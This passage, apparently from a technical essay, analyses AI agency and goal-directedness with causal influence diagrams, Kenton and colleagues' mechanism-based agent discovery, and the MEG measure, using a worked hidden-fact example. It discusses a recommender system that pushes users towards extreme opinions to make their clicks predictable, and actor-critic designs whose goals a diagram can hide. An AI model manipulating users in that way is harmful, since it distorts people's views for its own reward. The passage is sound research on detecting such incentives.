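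The condition about smaller sets then narrows this down. A guarantee helps the guesser only in settings where the coin would have given the wrong answer and the optimal policy the right one. Those settings have a total probability of 0.448, of which the guesser needs only 0.28, and each belongs to at least one smallest sufficient set. So the policy intentionally causes "yes" only in settings where the fact is "yes", and "no" only where it is "no", although it gives a wrong answer about a tenth of the time. Compared with this guesser, it also doesn't intend right answers that the coin would have produced anyway. In a similar case from Ward and colleagues, a spy signals so that enemy submarines head for a minefield, and intends them to go east only when the mines are in the east.

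The same guarantee works for the belief, so the policy also intends to end up believing the truth, as a means to answering correctly. Whether it intends the cost depends on the alternative policy. Guaranteeing the guesser the same cost would only lower its value, so the policy doesn't intend to incur that cost. If the alternative is instead to run all three computations every time, its value is 0.746. Guaranteeing it the lower cost of stopping early raises that value to exactly 0.78, so by this definition the policy intends to save the third computation.

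Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy it could follow. They also prove that intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive, so the two definitions agree about every variable in the diagram. The definition of intention also identifies which outcomes are intended, and in this example the intended answers are the true ones.

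### Redrawing the diagram

All of these verdicts depend on the causal graph. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes incentive analysis as descriptive, meaning that it identifies what the agent has an incentive to do in a given graph. The analysis doesn't supply the graph, and there is more than one reasonable way to draw it for a policy that chooses computations.

Hay and colleagues instead reward stopping with the expected utility of the best answer, which here is the probability of the leading one. If we draw this literally, the payoff becomes a score with a single arrow into it, from the belief. The answer then has no path to any utility, so the control incentives on the answer and on its correctness disappear, while those on the belief and the cost remain. The optimal policy and its value stay the same, but the test gives a different result because the reward is calculated from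 the belief rather than from the answer's correctness.

In this version, the fact still has some value of information, through the path fact → results → belief → score, but a policy that knew the fact would use it perversely. It would stop as soon as the evidence favoured the wrong answer by one result, since another result would probably weaken that lead. If the evidence favoured the right answer by one, it would continue, to reach a lead of two. Knowing the fact would raise the policy's net value only slightly, from 0.794 to 0.800, and would raise the chance of a wrong answer from 6 per cent to 24 per cent. With the original payoff, a policy that knew the fact would instead use it to avoid errors.

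A second way to redraw the diagram is to have the reasoner choose the computations and a client read the results and choose the answer. The diagram now has two decisions, and each utility must be assigned to the reasoner or the client. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses colours to match decisions with utilities. If the client receives the payoff and the reasoner bears only the cost, the reasoner has a control incentive only on the cost, and its best policy is to compute nothing. If the reasoner shares in the payoff and the client always gives the leading answer, the client is just another mechanism and the original verdict applies again.

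The analysis is harder when the client adapts. Suppose the reasoner's only reward is a rating from the client, who has learned from experience which ways of computing lead to correct answers. The payoff no longer lies on any path to the reasoner's utility, but the reasoner would behave much as if it did. Everitt, Fox and colleagues find this pattern in actor–critic learning, a common design in which one component (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility is its accuracy in predicting the real reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world and collect more reward, although it fails the single-decision test for a control incentive. A diagram that assigns decisions and utilities to separate agents can therefore leave out a goal that the system as a whole pursues. This matters for any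 proposal to make a reasoner harmless by having someone else choose the final answer.

Finally, one can leave the payoff out. If the cost stays, the diagram implies that the policy will never compute, which is false. If the cost is removed too, there are no utilities left and so no control incentives. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, keep utility even for a system that has finished training and no longer receives any reward. They accept that utility is then "a kind of fiction", but one that is useful for prediction because the system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. Their reasoning supports keeping the payoff in the diagram of a finished policy, although a diagram without utilities might seem more accurate because a table of stopping rules contains no payoffs.

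Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition that needs no utilities, in which one guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They tried this on the language model GPT-4, with a user who reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

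The corresponding test for the computation-selection policy is to guarantee that the answer will be right. If someone solved the problem again under that guarantee, the new policy would stop at once, so the correct answer would count as intended. A finished table of stopping rules, however, would keep computing until one answer led by two. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) handles such cases by assessing intent at the level of the design, where an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has its structure. On that reading, the intention to answer correctly is real, but it lies in the process that produced the table.

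## Changing how the world works and seeing whether the policy adapts

If the payoff changes, an optimiser that solves the hidden-fact problem again produces a new stopping rule, while a finished table stays the same. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is also optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

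A stopping rule can also be optimal by accident. A forecaster who waits, out of habit, until one answer leads by two behaves optimally when each computation deducts 0.05 from the payoff. An observer who watches the forecaster only at that deduction can't tell whether the rule comes from habit or calculation. If the deduction rises enough to make a smaller lead optimal, and the forecaster knows it, only a forecaster who calculates will stop sooner.

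### Mechanisms, and a mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues make this experiment precise by adding a second layer to the causal diagram. The ordinary variables, which they call object-level, take a value on each occasion. Each has a mechanism variable, which represents how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the decision-maker's policy. Arrows can also run between mechanisms, and an arrow from another mechanism into a policy means that the policy would be different if that mechanism were different.

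In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew this, it would choose left. It would also choose left if the ice reversed three moves out of four. The mouse's policy therefore responds to both the mechanism that places the cheese and the mechanism that governs slipping.

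The mouse has different reasons for these two responses. If its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice. Position matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the diagram, so the mouse's response to where the cheese lies has no such explanation. Kenton and colleagues mark this difference by calling some arrows between mechanisms terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

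- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter cuts every effect of W on the variables directly downstream of it.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism once the experimenter cuts every effect of V on the variables directly downstream of it.

The first test identifies what matters for its own sake, and the second identifies what adapts because of its consequences. To cut an effect, the experimenter changes the downstream variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its causes, and makes sure that any decision-maker knows about the change.

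Two algorithms turn this into a procedure. The first finds the arrows by taking two variables at a time, holding all the others fixed, varying one of the pair and drawing an arrow if the other changes. It does this for mechanisms as well as object-level variables, then runs the two cutting tests on every arrow between mechanisms. The second algorithm labels a variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow and a utility if its mechanism sends one. It then identifies the agents by grouping decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect. In the mouse example, the choice of direction is labeled a decision, getting the cheese a utility, and position neither.

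Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every decision-maker responds optimally to every change, in every situation it could face. Decision-makers must also break ties by a fixed order, so that they switch policy only when they have a reason to. The proof also assumes that the experimenter can set any mechanism to any function, and that only the mechanisms of decisions can receive terminal arrows.

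The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. It fails when two agents share a utility. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot assistant with a shared utility are counted as a single agent. A reasoner that chooses the computations and a client who chooses the answer would also be counted as one agent if they shared the payoff.

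### Intervening on the hidden-fact example

The causal diagram in the previous section showed the policy as an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues warn that this has caused confusion in earlier work, and their test requires the policy to be a mechanism. The decision is now how many computations the reasoner runs on one occasion and which answer it chooses. The other variables are the hidden fact, the results, the answer as the client receives it, the payoff and the cost.

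The fact, the results, the answer, the payoff and the cost each have a mechanism that an experimenter could change. For the fact, it is the prior probability of "yes", which is 0.5. For the results it is their reliability, for the answer it is the delivery to the client, for the payoff it is the pay scale, and for the cost it is the price of a computation. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes one mechanism and someone solves the problem again. The last column shows what the old rule, "compute until one answer leads by two, then give that answer", would earn after the change.

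| Change | Best rule after the change | Its net value | Net value of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lead of two | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Each computation costs 0.08 | Lead of one | 0.720 | 0.706 |
| A right answer pays 3 | Lead of three | 2.712 | 2.676 |
| Results become coin tosses | Answer at once | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Every answer pays 0.5 | Answer at once | 0.500 | 0.353 |
| Wrong answers pay 1, right answers 0 | Lead of two, then give the other answer | 0.794 | −0.088 |
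| "Yes" has a prior probability of 0.95 | Say "yes" at once | 0.950 | 0.794 |

Tripling the payoff has the same effect on the best rule as dividing the penalty per computation by three. That lowers the penalty to about 0.017, below the 0.023 at which computing until the lead is three becomes worthwhile. The best rule stops computing at once when a computation has a penalty but no benefit, either because the results are coin tosses and give no evidence or because every answer has the same payoff and the evidence is of no use.

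If the experimenter rewards wrong answers instead of right ones, the optimal policy reverses its answer but keeps the same stopping rule, because the reasoner still has to find out which answer is right in order to avoid it. An experimenter who recorded only the amount of computing would therefore see no adaptation. The same reversal occurs if the delivery swaps "yes" and "no", or if the computations go from being right 80 per cent of the time to being wrong 80 per cent of the time.

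This row assumes that the policy also chooses the answer. If the policy controlled only when to stop, and a separate, fixed rule always gave the more probable answer, further computing would make a right answer more likely. That now lowers the payoff, so the best policy would be to answer at once. The policy adapts in both cases, but what it changes depends on which choices the modeller includes in it.

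### Which arrows are terminal

The arrow from the pay scale to the policy is terminal because the policy responds to the pay scale and the payoff has no downstream effects to cut. This response would disappear if the reasoner's choice affected neither the delivered answer nor the cost, because all policies would then earn the same. The arrow from the price of computing to the policy is terminal for the same reasons, so the second algorithm labels both the payoff and the cost as utilities.

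The policy also adapts to the hidden fact's prior probability. With a prior of 0.95 for "yes", certainty would add only 0.05, the same amount that one computation subtracts. With a prior of 0.8, the reasoner starts where one "yes" result would have taken it from a prior of 0.5. It should stop if the first result is "yes", or once "no" leads by three. So there is an arrow from the fact's mechanism to the policy.

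Cutting the fact's effects on the results and the payoff tests whether that arrow is terminal. After the cut, the computations give no evidence about the fact, and the payoff no longer depends on the answer. The best policy is then to answer at once, whatever the prior, so the arrow is not terminal. The same kind of test shows that the arrows from the results' reliability and from the delivery of the answer are not terminal either. The policy adapts to all three mechanisms only because they affect its payoff.

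The test detects only goals that guide behaviour, so this verdict can't rule out a stake in something the policy can't affect, such as a forecaster's hope that the company made a profit. Suppose the pay scale included a bonus of 10 whenever the fact was "yes", whichever answer the reasoner gave. The bonus would add the same average amount to the value of every policy, so every rule in the table would stay the same.

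### The table and whoever wrote it

In the last column of the table, the rule never changes. It keeps choosing coin tosses, and it gives right answers even when only wrong ones are rewarded. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a finished stopping rule counts as an agent only when taken together with the process that optimised it. They reason similarly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the trained policy in general does not. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

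Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) describe the frozen case differently in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They point out that anything behaves optimally for a constant utility, so anything counts as a trivial agent. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which a frozen table does not do. They also prove that, under certain conditions, grouping parts with fixed mechanisms and describing the group as a whole cannot produce a non-trivial agent.

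Freezing is a matter of degree, because part of a reasoner can adapt while another part doesn't. Suppose the table lists probabilities instead of leads, so that the reasoner computes while the probability of the leading answer is below 16/17 and stops otherwise, and suppose it keeps its probabilities calibrated when the world changes. If the prior becomes 0.95, it answers at once, which is optimal. But if the results of its computations become coin tosses, its probability stays at 50 per cent, below the threshold, so it never stops. Its probabilities have adapted to the change, but the threshold is still the one that was optimal before it.

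A reasoner that solved the whole problem again before each question would pass the test without help from its designer. These problems are hard in general, so a practical reasoner is more likely to follow a rule optimised by another person or a training process. The goal-directedness shown by the test would then belong partly to that person or process.

### Variables that the diagram leaves out

The procedure labels only the variables that the modeller includes, so when a utility is missing, its direct causes look like goals. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer whose blueprint determines a thermometer, which determines whether the reading is correct. When the diagram includes all three variables, the procedure labels the correctness of the reading as the utility. If the modeller leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility and the designer appears to value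 that kind of thermometer for its own sake.

In the hidden-fact example, the direct causes of the payoff are the delivered answer and the fact. Suppose the modeller leaves the payoff out of the diagram, although the reasoner still receives it. Cutting the fact's effects in the diagram then cuts only its effect on the results. The reasoner can learn nothing from computing, but its best answer is still "yes" when the prior is 0.9 and "no" when it is 0.1, so its policy still responds to the prior. This response disappears if the reasoner's choice has no effect on the delivered answer or the cost, so the arrow from the fact passes both tests. The procedure labels the hidden fact as a utility, as if the forecaster cared whether the company had made a profit.

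This is a mistake, since the reasoner earns as much when the fact is "no" as when it is "yes". The payoff depends on whether the answer matches the fact, but when the payoff is left out, the procedure treats the reasoner as caring about each one separately. A variable for correctness would prevent the error, but Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use logically independent variables, and correctness follows by definition from the answer and the fact. Modellers could instead use an examiner's mark, which could in principle be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating utility as a function of the variables instead of as another variable in the graph. Such a function can depend on the answer and the fact together.

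An omission can also hide a goal. Kenton and colleagues run their procedure on a single-step version of actor–critic learning, which the previous section described. The actor's choice changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as decision-makers. The critic only makes estimates, but it counts as a decision-maker because those estimates would change if the world changed, and they would change because they affect its accuracy.

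An analyst who draws the actor as an ordinary variable, on the grounds that it only follows advice, would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world, even though it does so systematically. In that diagram, the critic is the only agent, and neither the state nor the reward lies between its estimates and its utility. Kenton and colleagues suggest a coarser diagram that treats actor and critic as one agent pursuing the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that this simplification is valid: interventions in the coarse model match interventions in the detailed one, and the combined agent responds optimally to the reward.

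A reasoner can have the same structure. Suppose an estimator turns the results of computations into probabilities, and its utility is accuracy. The stopping rule's utility is the estimator's confidence in the leading answer minus a penalty for computing. The stopping rule then tracks the truth only as long as something keeps the estimator accurate. For example, suppose the results become as random as coin tosses. If the estimator stays the same, its confidence is still 80 per cent after one result. The best stopping rule is then to run one computation and stop, for a utility of 0.75, although the answer is right only half the time. If the estimator adapts, its confidence stays at 50 per cent and the best rule is to answer at once.

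Their recommender example concerns an arrow that is easy to miss. A system rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme opinions, because this makes their clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of each person's original opinions. In the diagram, later changes to a person's opinions don't affect the reward, so the system appears to have no incentive to change them.

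Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. If engineers fit the model to data from past users who had seen recommendations, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the data, then the predicted clicks, and then the policy. The policy therefore adapts to how recommendations influence people, which is the sign Kenton and colleagues use for goal-directed influence. They conclude that one can trust incentive analysis of an ordinary diagram only when no arrow points to any mechanism other than a decision's.

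The control incentives in the previous section relied on this condition, because the pay scale there was fixed. If the payoff came from a grading model trained on clients' reactions, the policy would adapt to what clients like to hear, even if no client appeared in the diagram.

### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduced MEG in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where they object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their example is a mouse that sees where the cheese is and walks towards it. The procedure finds no agent if the modeller draws the cheese's location as an ordinary variable, but it finds one if the modeller redraws the same causal model with mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues call this arbitrary and define their measure on ordinary causal graphs. Ryan Carey raised a similar difficulty in a comment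 on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues. Physical systems don't come with their variables already sorted, so one would have to decide, for instance, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy.

The objection applies to the hidden-fact example too. Suppose a notice shows the price of a computation before each question, and the reasoner follows a table with an entry for every price, such as a lead of two at 0.05 and a lead of one at 0.08. If the price is an ordinary variable that the reasoner observes, the policy is the whole table, which never changes. But the policy is only the entry in use if the price is a mechanism, and that entry changes with the price. The reasoner behaves identically under both descriptions but counts as adapting only under the second.

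Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is unavoidable. One observer may count any change in output as adaptation, while another sees a fixed function from inputs to outputs. They argue that every ingredient of agency depends on such a choice, including the system's boundary and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame, so the disagreement is mainly about whether there is a principled way to choose one.

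A suggestion from Kenton and colleagues can serve as a partial reply. They propose putting the mouse in the same grid many times and letting it adapt only from earlier rounds. An intervention on a mechanism then lasts through all the rounds, and the experimenter measures the policy after learning has settled. An intervention on an object-level variable affects only one later round, too late for the mouse to adapt. On this reading, a mechanism is whatever persists from round to round. In the hidden-fact example, the prior, the reliability and the pay scale are mechanisms, while the fact and the results are object-level variables because they vary from question to question.

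This reply gives experimenters a usable rule for systems that face the same kind of problem repeatedly, but they still have to decide how long a round is. A price that changes every Monday persists across questions if a round is one question, but if a round lasts a month, the price varies within it. The rule is also little help with a system that acts only once.

MacDermott and colleagues concede that interventions might separate a system's true goal from a spurious one where their own measure cannot. Their measure uses behaviour in one set of conditions, where a spurious goal can predict the behaviour as well as the true goal does. They suggest that only the true goal would continue to predict the system's behaviour in new conditions.

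### What an adaptive policy has to know

A policy that adapts well to many changes must contain a lot of information about the world. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a precise version of this. The agent knows what has changed and must choose well without retraining. The changes are local interventions, which set, shift or flip a variable in a way that doesn't depend on other variables, and random mixtures of these. In almost all problems where the best policy depends on the environment but the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, the agent's optimal policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility.

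The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches, which can be done by hand in the hidden-fact example. An experimenter sets the fact to "yes" with probability m and to "no" otherwise, tells the reasoner m, and lets it see the result of one computation. The best answer switches from "no" to "yes" as m passes 0.2 if the result is "yes", and as m passes 0.8 if the result is "no". The first switching point implies that a "yes" result is four times as likely when the fact is "yes" as when it is "no", and the second implies that a "no" result is four times as likely when the fact is "no" as when it is "yes". Both are true only if the computations are right 80 per cent of the time, whichever value the fact has. The experimenter can therefore work out how reliable the computations are from the reasoner's answers alone.

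A fixed stopping rule provides much less information. With a penalty of 0.05 per computation, the best rule is to stop at a lead of two whether the computations are right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, so nobody could infer their reliability from the rule.

The theorem also holds approximately for agents that fall slightly short of the optimum. When the shortfall is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any such change. The hidden-fact example meets the restriction on the agent's influence. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

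Richens and Everitt take the utility as given, so these theorems establish what information a policy must encode but not what its goal is. A predictor would need the same causal model to give calibrated answers about all the same changes, so finding such a model inside a system wouldn't show whether the system was an agent.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent receives instructions made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering it choices between two such sequences, one can recover the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

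√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent, sequences of 51 subgoals reduce the error to 0.1. In experiments on random 20-state environments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, and its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

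This second theorem doesn't apply directly to choosing computations. It assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, whereas a lead can grow without limit and stopping is final. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

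Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. In the hidden-fact example, the reasoner can adjust to a new price or pay scale if it knows how often the results agree with the fact. Once an experimenter starts setting the fact, the reasoner also needs to know which causes which. If the fact causes the results, they remain 80 per cent reliable, but if the results caused the fact, setting it by hand would break the connection, and the reasoner should stop running computations.

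## Measuring how well a goal predicts the policy

The mechanism test requires an experimenter to change the world and see whether the policy changes with it, but often an observer has only a record of what a system did in one setting. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance, needs only that record and a way to work out what other policies would have achieved. It gives a number rather than the yes or no of the mechanism test. The observer supplies the utility as a hypothesis, so the causal graph need not already contain it.

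### Building the measure

Suppose an observer suspects that a system is pursuing a certain utility. The suspicion has to predict something before anyone can check it, and perfect behaviour would be too strict a prediction, since a mouse that wants cheese may still take a wrong turn. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence:

1. Choose a utility function.
2. For each average utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
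3. Among these, find the one that best predicts the observed policy, meaning the one that gives the highest average log-probability to the observed choices.
4. Subtract the average log-probability that random choice would give them.

As a formula:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

π is the observed policy, and π* ranges over the policies from the second step. The sum covers every decision D, n is the number of options at D, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

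Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and steps towards it 80 per cent of the time. The most random policy that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time behaves the same way. It gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50 nats. Choosing by coin toss gives an average of −0.69 nats. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, or one bit.

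The measure uses the most random policy because choosing it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the level of success. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it is also the safest prediction, because it minimises the expected loss when an adversary picks the true policy from all those consistent with the data. They measure randomness by causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the choices, given what the decision-maker knew at the time. Ordinary entropy would also count the randomness of the outcomes, so it would favour actions with uncertain results. That would be a serious flaw here, because every computation has an uncertain result.

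In a Markov decision process, every policy from the second step chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value includes a bonus for randomness in later choices. β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy. Earlier methods fixed β and inserted the utility directly, so doubling every utility made the same mouse look more goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by searching over β.

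Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives this form of imperfect goal pursuit from axioms. It is the only possible form if the usual independence axiom of expected utility applies only to chance events and two further conditions hold at the points of choice. On this account, whether to include the bonus for randomness depends on whether the agent values its own ability to choose. This matters for a reasoner that can stop, because stopping gives up its remaining choices.

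A shortcut makes the calculations easier. MacDermott and colleagues show that predictive accuracy stops improving when the predicted policy has the same average utility as the observed one. In a Markov decision process, it follows that

MEG = entropy of coin-tossing − entropy of the most random policy with the same average utility

For the first mouse, this again gives 0.69 − 0.50. The shortcut also shows a limitation of MEG, since for a given utility function, two policies with the same average utility have the same MEG, however differently they behave.

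### The bounds, and what a zero means

MEG can't be negative, because a random policy is always one of the available predictions. It can't exceed the sum of log n over all decisions, and it reaches that maximum when the observed policy is the only optimal one. A problem with more decisions can therefore yield a higher score. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and more decisions can provide more of that evidence.

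They also prove that MEG is zero for any utility the decisions cannot affect. All policies then have the same average utility, and the most random of them chooses uniformly at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, caution that you cannot tell from a score of zero what an agent wants. In a grid without cheese, no behaviour can score above zero, so a mouse searching desperately has the same score as one wandering about. The mechanism test has the same limitation.

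### Scoring the best-of-three policy

When the hidden-fact example allows at most three computations, the optimal policy is to stop after two results if they agree, and otherwise to compute a third and go with the majority. The reasoner has three decisions, each between computing and stopping, so the maximum is 3 bits.

A reasoner that stops early leaves some of these decisions unused. The calculation treats each unused decision as a choice between two options that have no effect, so every run contains three decisions and the most random policy picks each option with probability 1/2. If the calculation dropped unused decisions instead, the most random policy would favor computing, whatever the goal, because computing leaves more choices to make. It would compute with probability 3/4 at the start and 2/3 after one result. The convention matters mainly for policies that stop early, and the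 best-of-three policy never stops before its third decision.

| Hypothesised goal | Most random policy with the same average utility | Its entropy (bits) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff minus cost | Best of three | 0 | 3 |
| Final belief, under the best-fitting utility | Best of three | 0 | 3 |
| A correct answer | Best of three, but toss a coin when the first two results agree | 0.68 | 2.32 |
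| Which answer it gives | Toss a coin at every decision | 3 | 0 |
| The hidden fact | Toss a coin at every decision | 3 | 0 |

When the goal is payoff minus cost, every choice the policy makes is strictly better than the alternative, as the earlier solution of the capped example showed. No other policy averages 0.78, so the entropy is zero and MEG is 3 bits.

Now suppose the utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with nothing subtracted for computation. The policy still achieves the highest possible average utility, 0.896, but so do other policies. If the first two results agree, a third cannot change the answer, so computing it does not affect the utility. The most random of these optimal policies then stops or computes again with equal probability. The first two results agree with probability 0.68, so MEG is 3 − 0.68 = 2.32 bits.

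The policy also runs 2.32 computations on average. This matches the number of bits because correctness predicts with certainty every decision to compute, and each such decision adds one bit. Correctness predicts the decision to stop no better than a coin toss, so stopping adds nothing.

*The final belief.* Here the observer tries every possible utility on the belief at the end of the run and keeps the best. One that works is 1 when the reasoner is at least 16/17 sure of the leading answer, 0.5 when it is 80 per cent sure, and 0 when it is 50 per cent sure. After two results that agree, stopping gives 1. A third result would agree with probability 13/17 and otherwise bring the reasoner back to 80 per cent, for an average of 0.88, so it should stop. At a tie, another computation raises the utility from 0 to 0.5. After one result, stopping gives 0.5 and continuing averages 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5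 = 0.84, so the reasoner should continue. It should also continue at the start, where stopping gives 0. The best-of-three policy is again the only optimal one, and MEG is 3 bits.

A utility that depends only on which answer the policy gives can favour "yes", favour "no" or be indifferent. The policy answers "yes" half the time, and so does a reasoner that tosses a coin at every decision, as long as it breaks ties evenly. The coin-tossing reasoner's entropy is 3 bits, so MEG is 3 − 3 = 0. MEG is zero here because the policy gives the two answers equally often. The theorem about influence doesn't explain this zero, since the decisions do affect the answer.

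*The hidden fact.* The decisions cannot affect the fact, so the theorem applies and MEG is 0.

MacDermott and colleagues allow the observer to combine variables, including some that the decisions can't affect. For example, a system that follows instructions may appear goal-directed only when the instruction is one of the variables. The answer and the fact each have a MEG of 0, but together they have a MEG of 2.32 bits, because a utility that depends on both can reward an answer that matches the fact. No other utility on the pair predicts the policy better, since a third result after two that agree changes neither the answer nor the fact.

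### Why the belief scores at least as high as correctness

MacDermott and colleagues prove a general result about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose that, once we know the value of an intermediate variable, also knowing the decisions doesn't help us predict a later target. Then the policy's MEG for the intermediate variable is at least as high as its MEG for the target. In their words, an agent directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow.

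The proof turns any utility on the target into a utility on the intermediate variable by averaging. In the hidden-fact example, the target is correctness and the intermediate variable is the final belief. If a right answer has utility 1, then being 16/17 sure of the leading answer has utility 16/17, because such an answer is right that often. Every policy has the same average utility either way, so the most random policies are also the same. The belief can therefore predict the policy at least as well as correctness can, and it can do better if some other utility on the belief fits the behaviour more closely.

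This argument works only if the chance of being right, given the final belief, is the same for every policy. The causal diagram doesn't guarantee that, because the fact influences both the correctness of the answer and the results that the decisions respond to. Decisions and correctness could therefore still be related even when the belief is known.

A calibrated reasoner that stops when it is 80 per cent sure of an answer is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever policy it follows. For example, it can become 80 per cent sure of "yes" after a single "yes" or after "yes, no, yes". Each sequence is four times as likely when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no". The policy determines which of these sequences the reasoner stops at, but any set of them, taken together, is still four times as likely when the true answer is "yes".

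One worry about statistical tests is that researchers will collect data until they like the result. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) prove in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* that, for statistical tests in general, Bayesian odds stay calibrated under any stopping rule that depends only on the data so far, provided the prior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Calibration is an average under that prior, so it offers less reassurance to someone who doesn't really believe the prior.

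The condition can also fail inside a reasoner that can rerun an old simulation and mistakes the repeated result for new evidence. After seeing the same "yes" twice, it is 16/17 (about 94 per cent) sure but right only 80 per cent of the time. When two separate simulations both return "yes", it is equally sure and right 94 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the same belief then depends on which computations the policy chose, so the theorem no longer applies.

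When the condition holds, the best-of-three policy is at least as directed at its own belief as at being right, by MEG's standard. The theorem would give the same ranking for a reasoner that wanted only to be right and valued an accurate belief only as a means to that, so the ranking doesn't show that the policy values belief for its own sake. The ranking also holds for more distant targets. If a forecaster wants to move a share price, and the forecaster's decisions affect the price only through the final belief, the forecaster scores at least as high on belief as on the price.

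The extra 0.68 bits don't settle the question either. They arise because the best-fitting utility on belief treats a belief of 16/17 as high enough, which mimics the effect of the cost. Payoff minus cost reaches the same 3 bits without assigning any special value to belief.

### The first experiments

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. They scored policies against the true reward and against the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

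As they replaced more of the policy's actions with random ones, from 10 to 90 per cent, its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. The network's score fell from 26.1 to 0.09. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scored the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9. The network's score stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it was pursuing a narrower goal.

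The best-of-three policy shows the same pattern. Many policies achieve the maximum accuracy, so the goal of correctness has a MEG of 2.32 bits, while a narrower goal about belief fits the behaviour perfectly. In CliffWorld, the search for such goals was imperfect. With a single goal square, the network's average was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this kind of search can get stuck and guarantees only a lower bound.

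### Comparing a policy with those that random goals produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask the observer to propose a goal. They imagine two ways of generating a policy. The first draws a reward function at random and takes an optimal policy for it. The second draws a policy at random from all the possible ones. The measure is a ratio:

G(π) = P(π, if someone draws a random reward) ÷ P(π, if someone draws a random policy)

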